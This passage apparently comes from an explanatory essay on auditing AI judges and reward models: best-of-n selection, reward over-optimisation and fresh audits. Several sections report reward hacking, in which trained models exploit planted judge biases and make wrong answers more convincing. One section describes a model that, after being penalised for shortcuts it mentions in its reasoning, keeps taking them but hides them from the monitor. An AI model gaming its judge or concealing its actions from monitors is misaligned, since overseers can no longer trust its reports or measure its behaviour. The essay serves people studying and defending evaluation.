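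Limits are more useful when the evidence comes from somewhere else. An older audit of the same judge can support them if the outputs haven't changed much, and the developer can widen them to allow for some change. Staff can also plant violations and test how many the judge catches. If it catches at least 95% of all violations, its 1,200 flags imply at most 1,200/0.95 = 1,263 violations, or 12.6%. However, planted violations may be more obvious than real ones. In the running example, the audit implied that the judge caught only 84%, so a developer who relied on an easy test would set the upper limit on violations too low.

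Agreement between judges is weak evidence that their answer is right. When all nine judges in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. A developer who assumed independence would expect about one in 10,000 unanimous answers to be wrong, instead of about one in eleven.

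## What happens when outputs are selected or trained with the same score?

Suppose the developer deletes the 1,200 flagged outputs and publishes the other 8,800. The judge's violation rate falls to zero, because it passed every output that remains. But the earlier audit found eight violations among 400 unflagged outputs, so about 2% of the published set, or about 176 outputs, are violations. The judge overstated the violation rate by 1.2 points before the deletion and now understates it by about 2 points, although the judge and the remaining outputs haven't changed.

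Developers also generate many candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train a model until its answers score well. The score's errors then affect which outputs are produced or kept. Ordinary propensity estimation doesn't have this problem, because an analyst usually fits the selection model after doctors have chosen treatments or people have decided whether to answer a survey. The fitted model may be wrong, but nobody made those choices to exploit its errors.

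### The best of sixteen

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer has a true quality Q and a score S = Q + E, where E is the score's error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so S has variance 2.

The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The kept answer therefore has an average score of 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Its average quality follows from the rule for predicting one part of a sum from the total:

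$$E[Q\mid S]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\,S=\frac S2.$$

The top-scoring candidate's average quality is thus about 1.25. The other 1.25 of its score is error, because the highest score tends to go to a candidate that is both good and overrated.

An audit that samples from all the candidates would miss this. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and people label 400 of the 16,000 candidates at random. The errors in the labeled sample average about zero, so the score appears to need no correction. For the kept answers, whose true average quality is 1.25, the audit then gives an interval of roughly 2.40 to 2.60. More labels would only narrow the interval around 2.50. Even the exact average error of all 16,000 candidates would be close to zero, because it covers every candidate and not just the 1,000 answers the developer kept.

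Selection also reduces the coverage of intervals for single answers. The interval S ± 1.96 contains the quality of 95% of unselected candidates but only about 81% of kept ones. Conformal intervals also lose their coverage guarantee, because kept answers are not exchangeable with unselected ones.

Generating more candidates widens the gap. With 1,000 candidates per prompt, the kept answer has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. Selection still improves the answers here, but the gain in score is twice the gain in quality.

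The developer can do better by using the 400 labels to learn how quality depends on the score. In this example, answers with the same score have the same average quality whether or not the developer keeps them, so a fitted curve would show that answers scoring 2.50 have an average quality of about 1.25. But the developer needs labels at high scores to fit the curve there, which is the positivity problem again. About 15 of the 400 labelled candidates would score 2.5 or more. Only one candidate in 1,700 scores as high as 4.58, so for the best of 1,000 the curve would be an extrapolation.

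### Judges and verifiers that pick answers

Much of a real judge's agreement with reference labels may not help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and keep the best. Across all responses, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but selecting by score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the labels, and recognising an easy prompt doesn't help a judge choose among the responses to it. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the pairs.

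On a separate set of pairs, the captured share rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when the judge compared two responses directly. Some of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflated both figures. Landesberg recommends testing a judge on the selection task itself, because overall agreement is weak evidence of how well it selects responses.

Selecting outputs with a flawed score can make results worse. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot controller propose up to 75 short action sequences in a simulator. A verifier chose among them by predicting progress and safety violations. The researchers put known errors into the verifier and then scored the chosen actions with the correct simulator. In a frying-pan placement task, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while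 the true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

The researchers also tried a rule that allowed only actions the verifier predicted to be safe. At the same saved decision points, this rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. No filter based on the verifier's own predictions can remove these cases, because the verifier predicted that these actions were safe. Averaged over all 60 task cases, though, selection with the faulty verifiers raised safe completion from 43.8% with one candidate (no selection) to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The worst examples come from tasks the researchers chose because those tasks showed the problem clearly.

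Economists call this pattern the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows, so it may keep rising, or rise to a peak and then fall. Their algorithm for finding the peak needs true rewards for a set of outputs, so a developer can't tell from the score alone when to stop adding candidates.

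### Training against a reward model

The classic study of this problem in training is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and test smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, either by picking the best of up to 60,000 responses or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

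They measured the amount of optimisation by the distance d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions of the original and the optimised system. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 for 16 responses and 3.16 for 60,000. The gold score, measured from its starting value, fitted the formulas

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

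where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at d = α/β. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that range, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers much longer than people want. Independent normal errors, as in the best-of-16 example, cannot explain the fall, because with such errors expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues' gold model was a language model of the same general design as the proxies, so the experiment could not show what happens when human labels are wrong.

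A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measured how much extra data helps. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. Log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply.

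Recent experiments also show that the judge's error rate can change during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers. GPT-4o mini decided which criteria each answer met, and a separate panel of three stronger judges checked its decisions. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its decisions. During training, among criteria that had newly gained credit since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The 10.3% and 39% have different denominators and are not comparable, but the rise to 65% shows that an error rate measured early in training soon becomes outdated. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

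The decline can be quick. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal reasoning model, reports that the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Over the whole run, accuracy on a set of 320 questions fell by 43 points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes.

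Models trained against a flawed judge don't always exploit its flaws. Researchers have planted known biases in judges to see when models learn to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for such experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this work, reports that models exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A developer therefore can't predict the error after training from a list of the judge's known faults.

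### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change the evidence that a monitor reads. If a developer penalises a model for the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't tell which of these happened.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1,000 of 10,000 tasks and mentions it in 900 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags every mention, so it flags 9% of tasks. Dividing by its known sensitivity of 90% gives the correct rate of 10%. After training with a penalty based on the monitor's flags, the model still takes 1,000 shortcuts but mentions only 600, so the monitor flags 6% of tasks. Dividing by the old sensitivity now gives a published rate of 6.7%. The true rate is still 10%, and the published rate has fallen only because the model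 mentions fewer of its shortcuts.

An audit can detect this if reviewers look at what the model did, such as the files it changed or the tests it skipped. In a random sample of 400 of the 9,400 unflagged tasks, they would expect to find about 17 unmentioned shortcuts. If reviewers read only the reasoning, their reference labels would omit the same shortcuts as the monitor's flags.

### A fresh audit

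After selection or training, the outputs form a new finite population. An audit of that population works as before, however the developer arrived at the outputs, as long as the audit sample is drawn at random and after the selection or training. In the best-of-16 example, labelling 400 of the 1,000 kept answers would show that the score is about 1.25 too high on average, and the corrected estimate would be about 1.25 plus or minus 0.06.

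The result applies only to the outputs the auditor sampled from. If the developer trains the model further or changes the selection rule, the audit has to be repeated. Developers can also bias an audit by using its results to choose a model. Suppose they audit 16 versions of a model with 400 labels each, and every version has a true violation rate of 10%. Each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the lowest of the 16 estimates will average about 7.4%. To get an unbiased estimate for the chosen version, the developer needs labels that were not used to choose it.

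Fresh labels can also improve the score itself. Gao and colleagues consider splitting training into k equal rounds and retraining the reward model on new human feedback before each one. Under simplifying assumptions, this improves the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from two to three adds only 0.41βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains. The α term in Gao and colleagues' formula doesn't change with k, so new rounds don't remove the loss from selecting on independent noise.

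Even a careful audit depends on what its labels measure. In the medical experiment with the stronger training judge, the three-judge panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when the judges were given the list of criteria. Without the list, the same kinds of judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. An audit that used the training criteria as its reference labels would have shown an improvement, contrary to the judges' overall assessment.

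Training may also make mistakes harder for reviewers to spot. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a model trained against a judge without reference answers can learn to make wrong answers more convincing. If those answers also convince human reviewers, the audit will count them as correct. Reviewers then need evidence independent of the model's writing, such as a calculation they run themselves.

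### A separate score for measurement

Developers can use one judge for training and another for measurement, which costs less than repeated human audits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading every response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, every 20 training steps. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all of its scores by the same amount, so it can't make the gap between the two judges' scores grow during training. A growing gap is therefore a useful warning that the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

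The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because both judges may make the same mistakes. Suppose a second judge in the best-of-16 example has errors that also have variance 1 and correlation ρ with the first judge's. Selecting on the first judge's score raises the first judge's average error to 1.25 and the second judge's to 1.25ρ. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among three frontier judges, the second judge would still overrate the selected answers by 0.70. At their average of 0.24 between different models, it would overrate them by 0.30.

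Training can produce outputs that exploit faults both judges share. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained against judges that reason before answering. The models' outputs also fooled the separate gold judge, and the models reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses AI judges. A separate judge is therefore best used to flag possible problems between audits. Human labels on a random sample of the current outputs are still needed to measure its error.

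### Reweighting old labels

A developer who already has labels on unselected outputs may hope to reuse them. For best-of-n selection this is possible, because every kept answer was once an ordinary candidate. If a share F of the possible answers to a prompt score lower than a given answer, its weight is

$$w=n\,F^{\,n-1}.$$

With 16 candidates, the weight is 16 for the best answer and almost zero for an average one. The average squared weight for n candidates is n²/(2n − 1), which is 8.3 when n is 16, so 400 old labels are as informative as about 48 labels on kept answers. With 1,000 candidates, they are less informative than one such label.

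Training causes a worse problem, because the new model may write kinds of answers that the old one never wrote. Suppose the labelled answers are all plain prose, but 30% of the trained model's answers are bulleted lists. Reweighting the old labels shows that 5% of its prose answers are violations. The basic weighted average then gives 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% for all answers, which is correct only if no list is a violation. Dividing by the total weight instead gives 5%, which is correct only if lists have the same violation rate as prose. The labels can't show whether either condition holds, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%.

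The average weight, which should be close to 1, provides a partial check. Here it is about 0.7, which shows that the old model never gives about 30% of the new model's answers. Language models usually give even strange answers a tiny probability rather than zero. In theory the average weight is then 1, but much of that average comes from answers so rare under the old model that an ordinary sample won't contain any.

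A more sophisticated model can't replace the missing labels without further assumptions. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, comparisons provide no information about the quality of responses that weren't compared. Real reward models do generalise to similar responses, but over-optimisation occurs where they fail to generalise. In the example, the developer could keep the old labels for prose and collect new ones for lists. If reviewers label 200 randomly chosen lists and find 40 violations, the estimated overall violation rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.
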